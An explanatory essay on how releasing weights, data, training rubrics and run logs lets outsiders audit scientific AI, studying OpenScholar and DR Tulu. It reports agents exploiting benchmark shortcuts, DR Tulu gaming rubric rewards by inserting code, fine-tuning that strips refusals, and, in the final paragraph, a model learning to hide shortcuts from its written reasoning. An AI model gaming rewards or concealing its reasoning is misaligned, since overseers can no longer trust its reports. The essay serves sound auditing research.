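# Open release of scientific AI as a route to independent auditing

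## What can be released, and what an audit needs

Scientific AI is software that does part of a researcher's work. Some systems read papers and summarise them with references. Agents write and run the code for an experiment with little supervision. Other models predict the shape of a protein, the effect of a change in a genome, or the properties of a material that nobody has made yet. Developers test these systems and publish the scores, and other scientists decide how far to rely on the systems partly from those scores.

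In an independent audit, people whom the developer neither employs nor can silence test the developer's claims. The tests they can run depend on what the developer gives them access to. Some developers offer only a web page where users can type inputs, while others publish nearly everything that went into the system for anyone to download free. The argument for publishing is that outsiders will find faults the developer missed. The argument against is that some of the material is dangerous, private or commercially valuable, and that nobody can take it back once it is out.

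### The parts of a system

A developer can publish any part of a system and keep the rest private. The part most often released is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The weights also show how probable the model made every answer it did not give. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know the model's confidence in its top suggestion. Asking the model for a percentage is not enough, because the figure in its reply may not match its internal probabilities. The weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on new data and can reveal abilities that the model's refusals hide. A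 developer can offer some of this access through a controlled interface, so auditors need some access to the weights to answer these questions, but not always their own copy.

Inference code runs the weights on an input. It prepares the input, picks the output from the model's probabilities and cleans up the result, and each step can change the score. If an auditor without this code gets a lower score than the published one, they cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or their set-up was different from the original.

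An auditor who has the training code and data can retrain the model with one thing changed and see whether a fault goes away. This is the most direct way to find the cause of a fault, but retraining a large model costs more than most outsiders can afford.

The training criteria are the rules, rewards and rubrics that score a model's answers during training, together with the filters that select its training data. An auditor needs them to distinguish faults that training rewarded from faults that it failed to remove. Suppose a literature assistant keeps citing papers that do not support its sentences. An auditor with only the outputs would have to guess at the cause, but one who could see that the rubric gave points for the number of citations would know the cause and where to look for similar faults.

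The training data, or corpus, are the text, sequences or structures the model learned from. Only the corpus can show directly whether it contained the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination, which inflates scores. Auditors can also use the corpus to check the quality of the training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted. About 12,200 of them were there, and in a checked sample 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. Questioning a chatbot could not have produced that count. However, the count describes only what the data contain. Gracia accepts that the study does not trace any model's answers to the corpora it measured, and in a separate test on EU law, a model trained on legal texts preferred uncorrected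 passages no more often than its base model did.

Some systems also search a collection of documents or records while answering. This knowledge base is separate from the training data, and an auditor needs it to find out whether a bad answer came from a bad document or from misreading a good one. It needs its own check because models may fail to identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, 82 to 88% of the answers were that the article had not been retracted. A literature assistant therefore depends on its knowledge base to mark such papers. Marking seems to work, at least for legal texts. When Gracia put an erroneous passage of EU law beside its official correction, five models picked the correction 53%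 of the time. Once each passage carried a date and a label, the four larger models picked the correction 99 to 100% of the time.

Run logs record, step by step, the commands an agent issued, the files it opened and the results it got back. A final score of pass or fail leaves all of this out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that shortcuts can inflate such scores and that a pass can conceal dangerous actions. Shortcuts are common on some tests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 logs from 15 agent benchmarks for openings, such as readable answer files, and for agents that used them to score without doing the task. They found evidence of this in 67.0% of the logs from Frontier Science. Logs can also show that a fault lies in the testing software rather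 than the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used them to find a major bug in the software that connected agents to one benchmark, and dropped that software from its analysis.

### From black-box access to a full release

Managed access, in which a developer lets vetted people use a model or dataset under conditions, falls between black-box access and publication. It can be shallow or deep, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators query the model and learn a few facts about it, such as the standing instructions it receives and the topics its developer kept out of the training data. At the middle level, they also get answer probabilities and some of the model's internal activity, and can fine-tune the model on their own data. At the highest, they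 see the internal activity in full and can run controlled searches of the training data.

Other writers sort the same items into black, grey and white boxes but disagree on what goes where, so it is safer to name the item than the type of box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts training data under white-box access and logs and searchable document stores under grey. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put training data, source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

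*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed scale for published releases. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer adds | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, short factsheets on the model and its data | Run, study and alter the model, and build on it |
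| II, Open Tooling | Training, inference and evaluation code, test data, supporting software | Rerun the developer's tests and look for errors in the code |
| I, Open Science | Training data, the code that prepared them, weights saved during training, training logs, a full research paper | Search for contamination, follow the model's development, attempt to repeat the training |

White and colleagues concede that a Class III release is not enough to confirm all of a developer's claims. Their scale measures completeness and licensing, and they leave safety, bias and performance testing to others. Developers classify their own releases, and outsiders can dispute the classification. Under the framework, developers who cannot share data because of privacy or sensitivity should note the limits.

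The scale fits scientific systems imperfectly because it classifies models, and many scientific systems include more than a model. It has no entry for a knowledge base, so a literature assistant could in principle reach Class I while its document collection stayed private. It also has no separate entry for training criteria, so an auditor would have to piece them together from the training code, the preparation code and the datasets. The framework requires training logs but does not list an agent's run logs, although these could be included with the raw test outputs.

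"Open-weight" and "open source" also mean different things, though companies often call open-weight models open source. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. The term "open source" comes from ordinary software, where it means that a licence lets anyone use, inspect, change and pass on the program, and that the human-written source code is available. Weights have no human-written source text. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the finished artifact and says that the company usually keeps the blueprint, meaning the data, the choices made in selecting the data and the later rounds of training.

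In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 approved a set of labels meant to end the confusion. "Weights Available AI" comes with restrictions on use. "Open Weights AI" provides the weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the full training data, except for data that the developer cannot share, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which maintains its own definition of open-source AI and helped to draft the labels, points out that the exceptions cover only legal or technical impossibility. But a developer bound by privacy law could still use the label "Open Source AI" while publishing only a description of the data, which an auditor cannot search to check whether the model was trained on a test question. A fully open release, with weights, training data, training code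 and documentation all public, therefore provides more than the G7's "Open Source AI" label requires, and few developers go that far.

Licensing can also hinder an auditor. White and colleagues cite a survey of Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in which about 65% of the models had no licence. The Linux Foundation (2026) has since published OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI model releases, which the chipmaker NVIDIA plans to adopt for several of its open model families.

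### What openness guarantees

An auditor runs a system some number of times and infers from the results how it will behave for other people. Michaelov and colleagues ask when such inferences hold for language models. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, which turn input text into output text by a hidden procedure, and find three obstacles to making these inferences about closed models.

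A downloaded copy of a model stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model while researchers are still studying it. On a test of whether a number is prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

The next obstacle is that an outsider cannot tell which part of a chat product produced a given behaviour. The product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and a knowledge base. With the model's weights, a researcher can run the language model alone, but to trace a fault to one of the other components, the researcher needs those released as well.

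Closed products also withhold information that many tests require. One such test gives a model a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffed an old sweater instead. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to two words for the stuffing: "leaves", which is odd but possible, and "water", which is impossible. A user who sees only the model's top answer cannot compare these probabilities.

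Michaelov and colleagues list what each kind of model can be used for. A closed model is enough to show that a system can do a certain thing (an existence proof) and to produce solutions that someone can check. It would be enough for measuring a model, comparing it with another or explaining its behaviour from the outside only if its provider removed the obstacles. It is not enough for explaining behaviour by a model's internal workings. Open weights are enough for measurement and comparison, and sometimes for explanations of internal workings, though these may also require the training data or code.

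A black-box auditor can still prove that a fault exists, and this exception matters more for auditing than it may seem. One invented reference in a literature assistant's answer, or one set of dangerous instructions, is already a finding, even if the product changes the next day. But the auditor cannot reliably establish how often the fault occurs in a stable version, or why.

The paper also describes the limits of openness. If the training data remain unpublished, outsiders don't know how much they overlap with the test data, and the score may mean little. Even a fully open release does not ensure that the test data are relevant, that the model performs well on them, that a score measures what its name suggests, or that an association between two measurements is causal. These depend on the study's design. The paper argues from examples and does not count how often studies of closed models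 have gone wrong. It also covers only language models. A protein model that everyone runs from the same file has no hidden instructions to affect the result, but overlap between its training and test data can make its score misleading in the same way.

### Three things an audit may ask

To check whether the reported results are right, auditors need the version of the system that the developer tested, the evaluation code and the test data. For an agent, they also need the run logs. If they suspect contamination, they need the training corpus too.

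Auditors can also check whether the system fails on cases nobody has tested, such as a rare disease or a family of proteins very different from those in the training data. They can often find such failures with black-box access, unless the developer tightly limits the number of queries. Having the weights removes that limit, and having the training corpus helps auditors choose which cases to test, since a model is more likely to fail on what is rare there.

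Testing whether someone could misuse a system matters most for dual-use systems, those useful for legitimate research and also for causing serious harm. The tester has to do what a hostile user would do. Anyone who runs a model from its weights can switch off the filters around it and use fine-tuning to weaken its refusals, so testers who leave these safeguards in place learn little about how a model with public weights could be misused. The access needed for a thorough test also makes misuse easier. This is much less of a problem when an auditor only wants to recompute a score. Developers can have misuse tests done in private, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done by giving government institutes in the United States and Britain access to models before release.

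### The argument for release

Set out in full, the argument that a developer should publish a system so that outsiders can audit it has five premises.

1. Developers miss faults in their own systems.
2. Outsiders could find those faults if they had the right materials.
3. Outsiders will in fact look, and can publish what they find.
4. No narrower form of access would do as well.
5. The harm from release is smaller than the gain.

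The first three premises imply only that publication would reveal faults. A company that prefers to invite auditors can accept all three and reject the fourth. The argument also has to be made separately for each part of a system, since the fifth premise might be true of a model's evaluation code but not of the patient records in its training data.

Part of the support for premise 1 comes from experience in other industries. Brundage and colleagues write that this experience justifies outsiders' distrust of companies "checking their own homework". Developers can answer that they know their systems best and outspend every outside tester, so any problems they miss may be minor.

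The same imbalance is also evidence against premise 2. Outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and tools of the company they assess. Tan and colleagues add that weights are unusable without hardware and engineers to run them, and that people who lack the training data and the later training methods can observe a model's outputs but cannot verify claims about its safety.

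On premise 3, publishing a model doesn't oblige anyone to examine it. Tan and colleagues doubt that volunteers and underfunded organisations can sustain the long effort that safety testing requires. White and colleagues are more hopeful, and point to the 2024 XZ attack, in which the open-source community identified and reported sabotage in a widely used program. But XZ is code, which programmers can read line by line, unlike model weights. The second half of the premise is better supported. Evaluators under contract negotiate their publication rights with the company they are evaluating, whereas someone who downloads a model under an open licence needs no such contract.

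Many people who want more auditing dispute premise 4. Brundage and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements under which auditors could interview staff, read incident reports and board minutes, and test versions of a model with the safeguards removed. No public release contains all that. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which an evaluator can study a model's internal activity while the weights stay on the company's servers. Companies have so far granted much less access. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators had rarely if ever received training data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Tan and colleagues add that a company can revoke access, and that researchers often cannot verify which version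 they are testing. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether one compares publication with managed access as its designers describe it or as companies have practised it.

Premise 5 covers the whole dispute over open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, puts independent scrutiny first among the benefits. Regulators, universities and civil society can check a developer's claims, and testers can attack a model with the tools that a real attacker would have. Open weights also let a hospital keep its data on its own premises, let poorer laboratories build on expensive work, and spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries. The paper also lists drawbacks. Developers can't see how people use the model, users can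 easily strip out safeguards, and a single flaw spreads to every application built on the same weights.

The strongest objection is that nobody can recall released weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. When people outside the company found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. This also limits the benefit of auditing. If an outsider finds a serious fault in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work and their owners may never update. Owners who hear of the fault can at least repair their own copies without waiting for the developer, which users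 of a closed product cannot do.

Releasing a corpus may expose private records, and a detailed account of how a company selected its data may be valuable to a competitor. For the weights, Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can change its safeguards or plans before making the files public.

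## OpenScholar and DR Tulu, two literature assistants released in full

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with other scientific text, and it could write literature reviews and suggest references. Galactica had no knowledge base, so it produced references from what it had learned in training. Users of the public demo soon posted examples of its invented references and its fluent articles about things that never happened, including a history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down within three days.

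Galactica's weights stayed available for non-commercial use in five sizes, together with code to run them. Meta also published a paper describing the training corpus, but not the corpus itself. A web browser was enough to find the model's faults, but explaining them was harder because, without the corpus, users could not check whether a false statement came from a bad paper or the model had made it up.

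The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington have since released two assistants with far more of their parts: OpenScholar in November 2024 and DR Tulu in November 2025. For OpenScholar, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) lists the code, the language model, the two models that find and rank papers, the knowledge base with its search index, the training data and the test data. Neither release is complete, because the developers made OpenScholar's language model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 and DR Tulu by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3, and neither company has published the corpus behind its model. Ai2 has published the corpus behind its own Olmo models, but neither assistant uses them.

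### How OpenScholar writes an answer

OpenScholar's knowledge base comes from peS2o, the public corpus in which Gracia looked for retracted papers. The developers cut 45 million open-access papers into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024, *OpenScholar*). A small model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

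The same model also turns each question into an embedding, and the system fetches the 100 nearest passages. It adds results from two outside services: the ten most-cited papers for each set of keywords from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine, and ten results from academic sites through a web search. Another model, the reranker, then processes the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. This takes more computing than comparing embeddings, but it is better at rejecting passages that merely share a topic with the question. The system gives extra weight to highly cited papers, takes at most three passages from any one paper, and keeps the best ten when a question needs several papers.

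The language model drafts an answer from those ten passages, with numbered citations. It then writes up to three criticisms of its draft, for example that the answer covers only one kind of experiment. If addressing a criticism requires more material, it searches again before revising. Finally, it looks for claims that still need citations and adds them from the retrieved passages.

The developers removed these steps one at a time and reran the system on 100 computer science questions. The citation score in the table reflects both whether each claim that needs a citation has adequate support and whether each citation supports its claim.

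| Version of OpenScholar with its own 8-billion-weight model | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without fine-tuning (plain Llama 3.1) | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the reranker | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Without self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without the final citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 |

The reranker matters most for citations. Self-feedback, which the developers present as a main feature of the system, made almost no difference to correctness here, and the citation score was slightly higher without it. It did help when the system used GPT-4o, a larger closed model from OpenAI, to write its answers. Because the parts are public, anyone can repeat these removal tests on questions from another field.

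### The evaluation in *Nature*

*Nature* published the OpenScholar paper in February 2026. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the journal's press release, puts OpenScholar ahead of GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness and ahead of PaperQA2, a literature assistant built on GPT-4o, by 5.5%. These figures match gaps in the 2024 preprint, where OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. They are therefore points on a scale and not percentages. (The preprint's own abstract gave the margins as 5% and 7%, which do not fit its results table.)

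The evidence for correctness comes from a small part of the benchmark. ScholarQABench, which the developers built for the purpose, has 2,967 new questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Of these, 2,759 have no model answer or marking scheme, so they can test only citations. The correctness margins come from the 100 computer science questions that have a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. These points make up 60% of the score, and the other 40% is for general qualities such as length, expertise and the use of citations and excerpts. A version of GPT-4o did the marking.

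GPT-4o also answered those questions without search. When the developers gave it passages from OpenScholar's knowledge base, it scored 52.4, slightly above OpenScholar's small model, although its citations remained worse (31.1 against 47.9). So the knowledge base accounts for the lead in correctness over GPT-4o, and the rest of the system mainly improves the citations. The best-known result, that GPT-4o invented 78 to 90% of its references, needs the same caution because the model was citing from memory, as Galactica had done.

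The developers also asked 16 scientists to compare answers to 108 questions with answers that other experts had spent about an hour writing. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's small model to the human expert 51% of the time, OpenScholar with GPT-4o as the writer 70% of the time, and GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. Length may explain part of OpenScholar's advantage. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words, against 424 for the humans. To test this, the developers shortened the GPT-4o version's answers to 50 questions to about 333 words, and experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases. But the judges spent only about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues concede that the judges may have assessed the writing without checking the facts and citations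 closely.

The models in the comparison are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The *Nature* results are a good reason to give a model a searchable collection of papers, but they don't measure how OpenScholar compares with the assistants scientists can use today.

### Tracing one false claim

Suppose a user asks whether a drug prevents migraine. The assistant answers that the drug halves the number of attacks and cites a trial. The claim is false, and an auditor wants to know why the assistant made it.

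The auditor first checks the cited passage. If the passage contains the claim, the assistant has accurately reported a bad paper, and the knowledge base needs correcting, for instance by marking the paper as retracted.

If the passage does not contain the claim, the auditor searches the knowledge base for a passage that gives the correct result. There may be none, perhaps because the relevant trial is behind a paywall. If there is one, the auditor can check whether it failed to reach the first hundred or the reranker removed it. The auditor then puts the correct passage among the ten by hand and runs the question again several times, because the model's wording varies. If the false claim disappears, the retrieval caused it.

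If the correct passage was among the ten, the language model is at fault. The successive drafts show when the claim appeared. The model may have misread the passage in its first draft, or written the claim from memory and attached a citation at the end. In a similar case that Asai links to, OpenScholar cited a paper by Si and colleagues that it had never retrieved.

To find out whether fine-tuning caused the mistake, the auditor gives the same ten passages to the plain Llama 3.1. If that model makes the same mistake, the cause probably lies in Meta's earlier training, and the auditor can't trace it further because nobody outside Meta can search the training corpus. If it answers correctly, the auditor can look for similar mistakes in the 130,000 fine-tuning examples. The filter on those examples is a reasonable place to start, because the larger Llama model that wrote the synthetic answers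 also graded them and may have passed its own errors. It kept answers that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for organisation and for factual precision and citation accuracy. To prove that the suspect examples caused the mistake, the auditor would have to retrain the model without them, which is affordable for a model of this size.

Even with everything downloaded, the auditor may get different results from the published ones for two reasons. The Semantic Scholar and web searches run on live services whose results change, so a rerun may not retrieve the original passages unless someone saved them. The published scores also come from an older version of the knowledge base, which includes papers up to January 2023, while the later version includes papers up to October 2024.

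A black-box tester can read the cited trial and find that it does not support the claim, but can then only rephrase the question and guess at the cause of the error. If the second answer is right, the new wording may have retrieved a better passage, or the model may have used the same passage more accurately. The tester may also not be testing the system described in the paper. Price (2024), in *Research Tools (Prototype)*, noted that OpenScholar's demo at launch searched only computer science papers, so a poor answer about migraine would have revealed little about the full knowledge base.

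OpenScholar's developers had the same problem when evaluating competing systems. They could not score the citations of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, because its interface did not show which passages it had used. PaperQA2's code was public but its collection of papers was not, so they built a substitute from papers their own system suggested, excluding paywalled ones. They warn that this may have limited how faithfully they reproduced PaperQA2.

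An auditor could do most of the migraine investigation without a public release. An interface that showed the retrieved passages and the drafts, and let the auditor swap passages, would be enough to distinguish a bad source from bad retrieval or bad reading. Only tracing the error to fine-tuning requires the training examples and the earlier model, and a developer could provide those under managed access too.

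### What outsiders have tested

Two years after OpenScholar's release, few outsiders seem to have audited it, though some have reused it. *Medea*, an AI agent that looks for drug targets, includes a tool called OpenScholarReasoning that turns a set of screened papers into a report. Such reuse can reveal faults, but its purpose is to get work done. Ai2 wrote on 30 November 2026 that its open releases had let independent researchers uncover problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. None of the four examples it gave is about a literature assistant. Three concern Olmo, and the fourth concerns the reuse of human-written text.

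The most useful outside evidence about OpenScholar comes from Gracia, who was not studying it. More than a year after OpenScholar's release, Gracia counted the retracted papers in peS2o. The count also applies to OpenScholar's knowledge base, which is made from peS2o, to the extent that the versions match. Most of those papers carried no notice of the retraction, and models seldom recognise a retracted paper unaided. OpenScholar also gives extra weight to citation counts, so a famous retracted paper could rank highly. The count doesn't show how often OpenScholar cites such papers, but the release makes this easy to measure by asking about the findings of retracted papers and recording what the retriever returns. Gracia could have made the count from a published list of the papers' identifiers, but needed their text to check whether it mentioned the retraction.

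Closed assistants can be tested only from the outside. *Artificial intelligence’s contribution to biomedical literature search* tests ChatGPT in the role of a librarian answering a student. The researchers gave it web access, swapped in plugins made for finding papers, and varied how they asked the question, but they could not change how a plugin ranked papers.

DR Tulu has had more attention from testers. It is a deep research agent that plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), published in July 2026, eight months after DR Tulu's release, tested how twelve such systems cope with bad evidence. The researchers replaced each agent's search tool with a language model that wrote a new document for every query. They controlled how often these documents looked untrustworthy, were irrelevant or contained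 false statements. The test used 400 questions from two general-knowledge benchmarks.

With good documents, DR Tulu answered 59.8% of the questions correctly. When every document had correct content but appeared to come from a disreputable site, accuracy fell to 40.9%. The share of runs that ended without an answer in the required format rose from 10.8% to 34.6%. When every document was relevant but false, DR Tulu gave a confident wrong answer 59.1% of the time. Irrelevant documents misled it less often, in 33.8% of cases. Other open-weight agents hardly reacted to disreputable sources, while OpenAI's small GPT-5 models more often declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of attempts.

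Rousseau and colleagues suspect that narrow training rewards make the open agents brittle. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the agents also differ from the GPT models in size and many other ways. The test is also a limited measure of a literature assistant, because the questions have short answers, each search returned a single artificial document, and DR Tulu was trained mainly to write long reports.

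Most of this test did not require the weights. The closed GPT models accept a search tool supplied by the user, so the researchers could give them the same kinds of documents, which a finished product with its own built-in search would not have allowed. One comparison did require control of the software around the model, because the researchers ran DR Tulu with its written reasoning cut off as soon as it began. Given irrelevant documents, this version mostly answered wrongly, whereas the normal version more often failed to produce a valid answer. This suggests that the reasoning prevents some false answers but causes some failures to answer.

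Two other groups used the release to make comparisons. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) ran DR Tulu before and after reinforcement learning, the final stage of its training. Outsiders can measure what that stage changed only because Ai2 published both sets of weights. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vague questions, replaced DR Tulu's own model with GPT-5.4 in DR Tulu's agent software. Both models had the same search tools and a limit of 15 calls to them, so differences between their answers could not come from the tools available.

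### Papers the knowledge base leaves out

Copyright law restricts what a developer can put in a knowledge base and, even more, what it can publish. OpenScholar's collection contains only open-access papers, and Asai acknowledges that this can make its answers significantly worse in fields where paywalls are common. When its web search finds a paywalled paper, the system can use only the abstract. An abstract usually gives the main result without the details that qualify it, so a review may draw on the full text of free papers but only the main results of paywalled ones.

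The effect of paywalls is hard to see in the published scores. The correctness margins come entirely from computer science questions, and much computer science is free to read. ScholarQABench has no questions from the social sciences. A reader who sees ten good citations also has no reason to suspect that the most important trial is missing, or that OpenScholar has credited a method to a free paper that merely mentions it. Asai reports that the system sometimes cites a later paper in place of the original. Paywalls are one possible cause. The extra weight given to highly cited papers may also bias the system against recent work, and expert judges complained that some suggested papers were outdated.

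An auditor who has the knowledge base can compare it with a full bibliography of a field and show which journals, years or topics it covers poorly. A company that pays publishers for access could offer wider coverage, but it could not release the collection for inspection. It could still publish the list of titles, which would show the gaps without copying any text. Asai suggests another compromise, in which an assistant may read paywalled papers but must not reproduce long passages, and sends the reader to the publisher.

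### How rubrics trained DR Tulu

OpenScholar's developers used rubrics to test the system after training, while DR Tulu's used them to train the model. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2025) first fine-tuned Qwen3 on about 16,000 examples, most of them records of GPT-5 carrying out a research task with search tools. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to behave as it did in the attempts that scored above average. That stage covered about 9,000 questions and took 25 days.

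A long report can be good or bad in many ways, so each question gets its own rubric. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric items, given the results of a web search on the question. Each item has a weight, which is negative if the item describes something undesirable. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the finished report on each item, giving 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The report's score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.

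Take the migraine question again, with three invented items. Reporting the result of the largest trial has a weight of 3, and describing side effects has a weight of 1. Padding the report with cited but irrelevant statements has a weight of −2. Report A gives the trial result, touches on side effects and has no padding:

(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.875

Report B covers both subjects fully but is heavily padded:

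(3 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5

Training therefore pushes the model towards A. Without the item on padding, B would have scored 1 and A would still have scored 0.875, so training would have rewarded the padding.

Nobody can foresee every trick of this kind, so the rubrics change during training. At each step GPT-4.1 compares the model's latest reports and writes new items for strengths and faults that the existing rubric missed. It was told to look for faults such as copying search results word for word to make the citations look precise. In a trial run on a single question, the model began inserting Python code into a survey article, new items penalised this, and the code became rarer. The software keeps the items on which the reports differ most and drops any new item on which they all score the same. Small extra rewards encourage correct formatting, searching and citation.

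The developers compared several kinds of rubric. Training with one general rubric for all questions lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 53.9, while training with rubrics informed by a web search raised it to 56.7. In a longer experiment with a different starting model, training with evolving rubrics gave a score of 58.2, compared with 57.3 for search-based rubrics that stayed fixed. That last gain is small and comes from one run of each kind.

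### What a reader of the criteria could catch

A specialist could find some faults by reading the rubric items for their own field, without running the model. A language model checked the initial items that made specific factual claims and judged 97% of the claims correct. Initial items stay in force throughout training, so a wrong one keeps rewarding a false statement. Later items are harder to audit. The instructions that produce them are public, but GPT-4.1 would write different items on another run, so an auditor needs a saved record of the items used in training.

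The scoring rules point to other likely weaknesses. The rubric score is based only on the final report, so a model could write a claim from memory and find a citation afterwards without losing rubric marks. Rubric items that score the same for every attempt at a question are dropped, so if every attempt cites the same retracted paper, an item against citing it has no effect. Keeping the item would not help, because training responds only to differences between attempts. This method therefore misses any fault that the model always commits, and an auditor who knows this would look for errors that occur in every attempt at a question.

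The developers switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 1,900 training steps because it had stopped improving and slowed training. No one could learn this from the final weights, and an auditor would want to check whether citations got worse after that. The finished model did cite well at least on the science benchmark, where 88.6% of its citations supported their claims, up from 65.3% before reinforcement learning.

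The criteria also help to interpret the scores. DR Tulu beat OpenAI's commercial Deep Research on that benchmark by 86.8 to 79.6. OpenAI's system scored slightly higher on the content of its answers, and DR Tulu's lead came entirely from citations, which its training had explicitly rewarded. Better citations help scientists check claims, but they are not evidence of better knowledge. The 79.6 also appears to be an error, because the four scores for OpenAI's system in the breakdown average 76.9. Two digits seem to have been swapped. Anyone can find the discrepancy by averaging the scores, and correcting it does not change the ranking.

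The download page for Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* lists higher scores than the paper on all four long-form benchmarks. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the page lists 75.9, while the paper gave 80.1 for a version from about halfway through the main training run. Longer training on long reports may have reduced the model's accuracy on simple facts. An outsider would need the intermediate weights as well as the final ones to test that.

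### Whether published criteria are easier to game

Developers have a reason to keep criteria secret, because people who know how a system awards marks can tailor what they do to earn them. How much this matters depends on who those people are.

A model in training learns what scores well by trial and error, without needing to read the rubric. DR Tulu did this with its Python code, and would have done so even if Ai2 had kept every rubric item private. Publishing the rubric after training cannot make that model's behaviour worse, and it gives outsiders a chance to notice tricks that the developers missed.

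Rival developers are a more serious concern, because they can tune a new system to a published test. Asai and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own benchmark. Their annotators often asked for background and elaboration that a question did not strictly require, and future systems could add these to score higher without giving better answers. This is a good reason to keep some test questions and their rubrics private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rubrics used in a finished training run, though a developer who plans to reuse those rubrics as a test should keep the training and test sets separate.

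Authors and website owners might also exploit a literature assistant. Knowing that OpenScholar favours highly cited papers, they could trade citations. Open release makes exploitation easier because they could run the retriever on their own computers and privately rewrite a page as many times as it took to rank first. However, such an attack would use the retriever and the reranker, which a developer could withhold while publishing the training rubrics. The case for secrecy is plausible, but none of these papers measures how much it protects a system.

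### Records of training

DR Tulu searched the live web during training, so its training can't be repeated exactly. An outsider who reran the code would get different search results and different tool failures. The developers mention that one search tool failed for an extended period during training and that the model kept improving anyway.

DR Tulu 2, which Ai2 released on 1 December 2026, avoids the problem. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a method that begins with a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as names or user queries. An AI agent explores the collection from each starting point and writes a question and the criteria for marking its answer. The software then predicts what a model might search for, fetches the relevant web pages once, and stores them. All later training searches run on the stored copy. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*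 reports a search cost of $17.52, compared with $4,548 on the live web.

The developers adopted this method for speed and cost, but it also helps auditors. Ai2 has published the stored environments with the weights and the training code, so an outsider can train a new model with the same questions, documents and marking criteria, changing only one of them. In one such experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and later did better on the live web. Auditors could test in the same way whether a model trained among retracted papers learns to rely on them. They could also check the marking criteria for errors, since an AI agent wrote them together with the questions. The new model has half as many weights as DR Tulu and averages 49.3 across ten benchmarks, against 39.6 for the best earlier open agent. Outsiders have had only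 a few days to examine it.

A record of the rewards and penalties can matter as much as a record of the searches. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally also applies to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model might then learn to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning while still taking them. The developer would see fewer shortcuts in the written reasoning and could mistake this for success.

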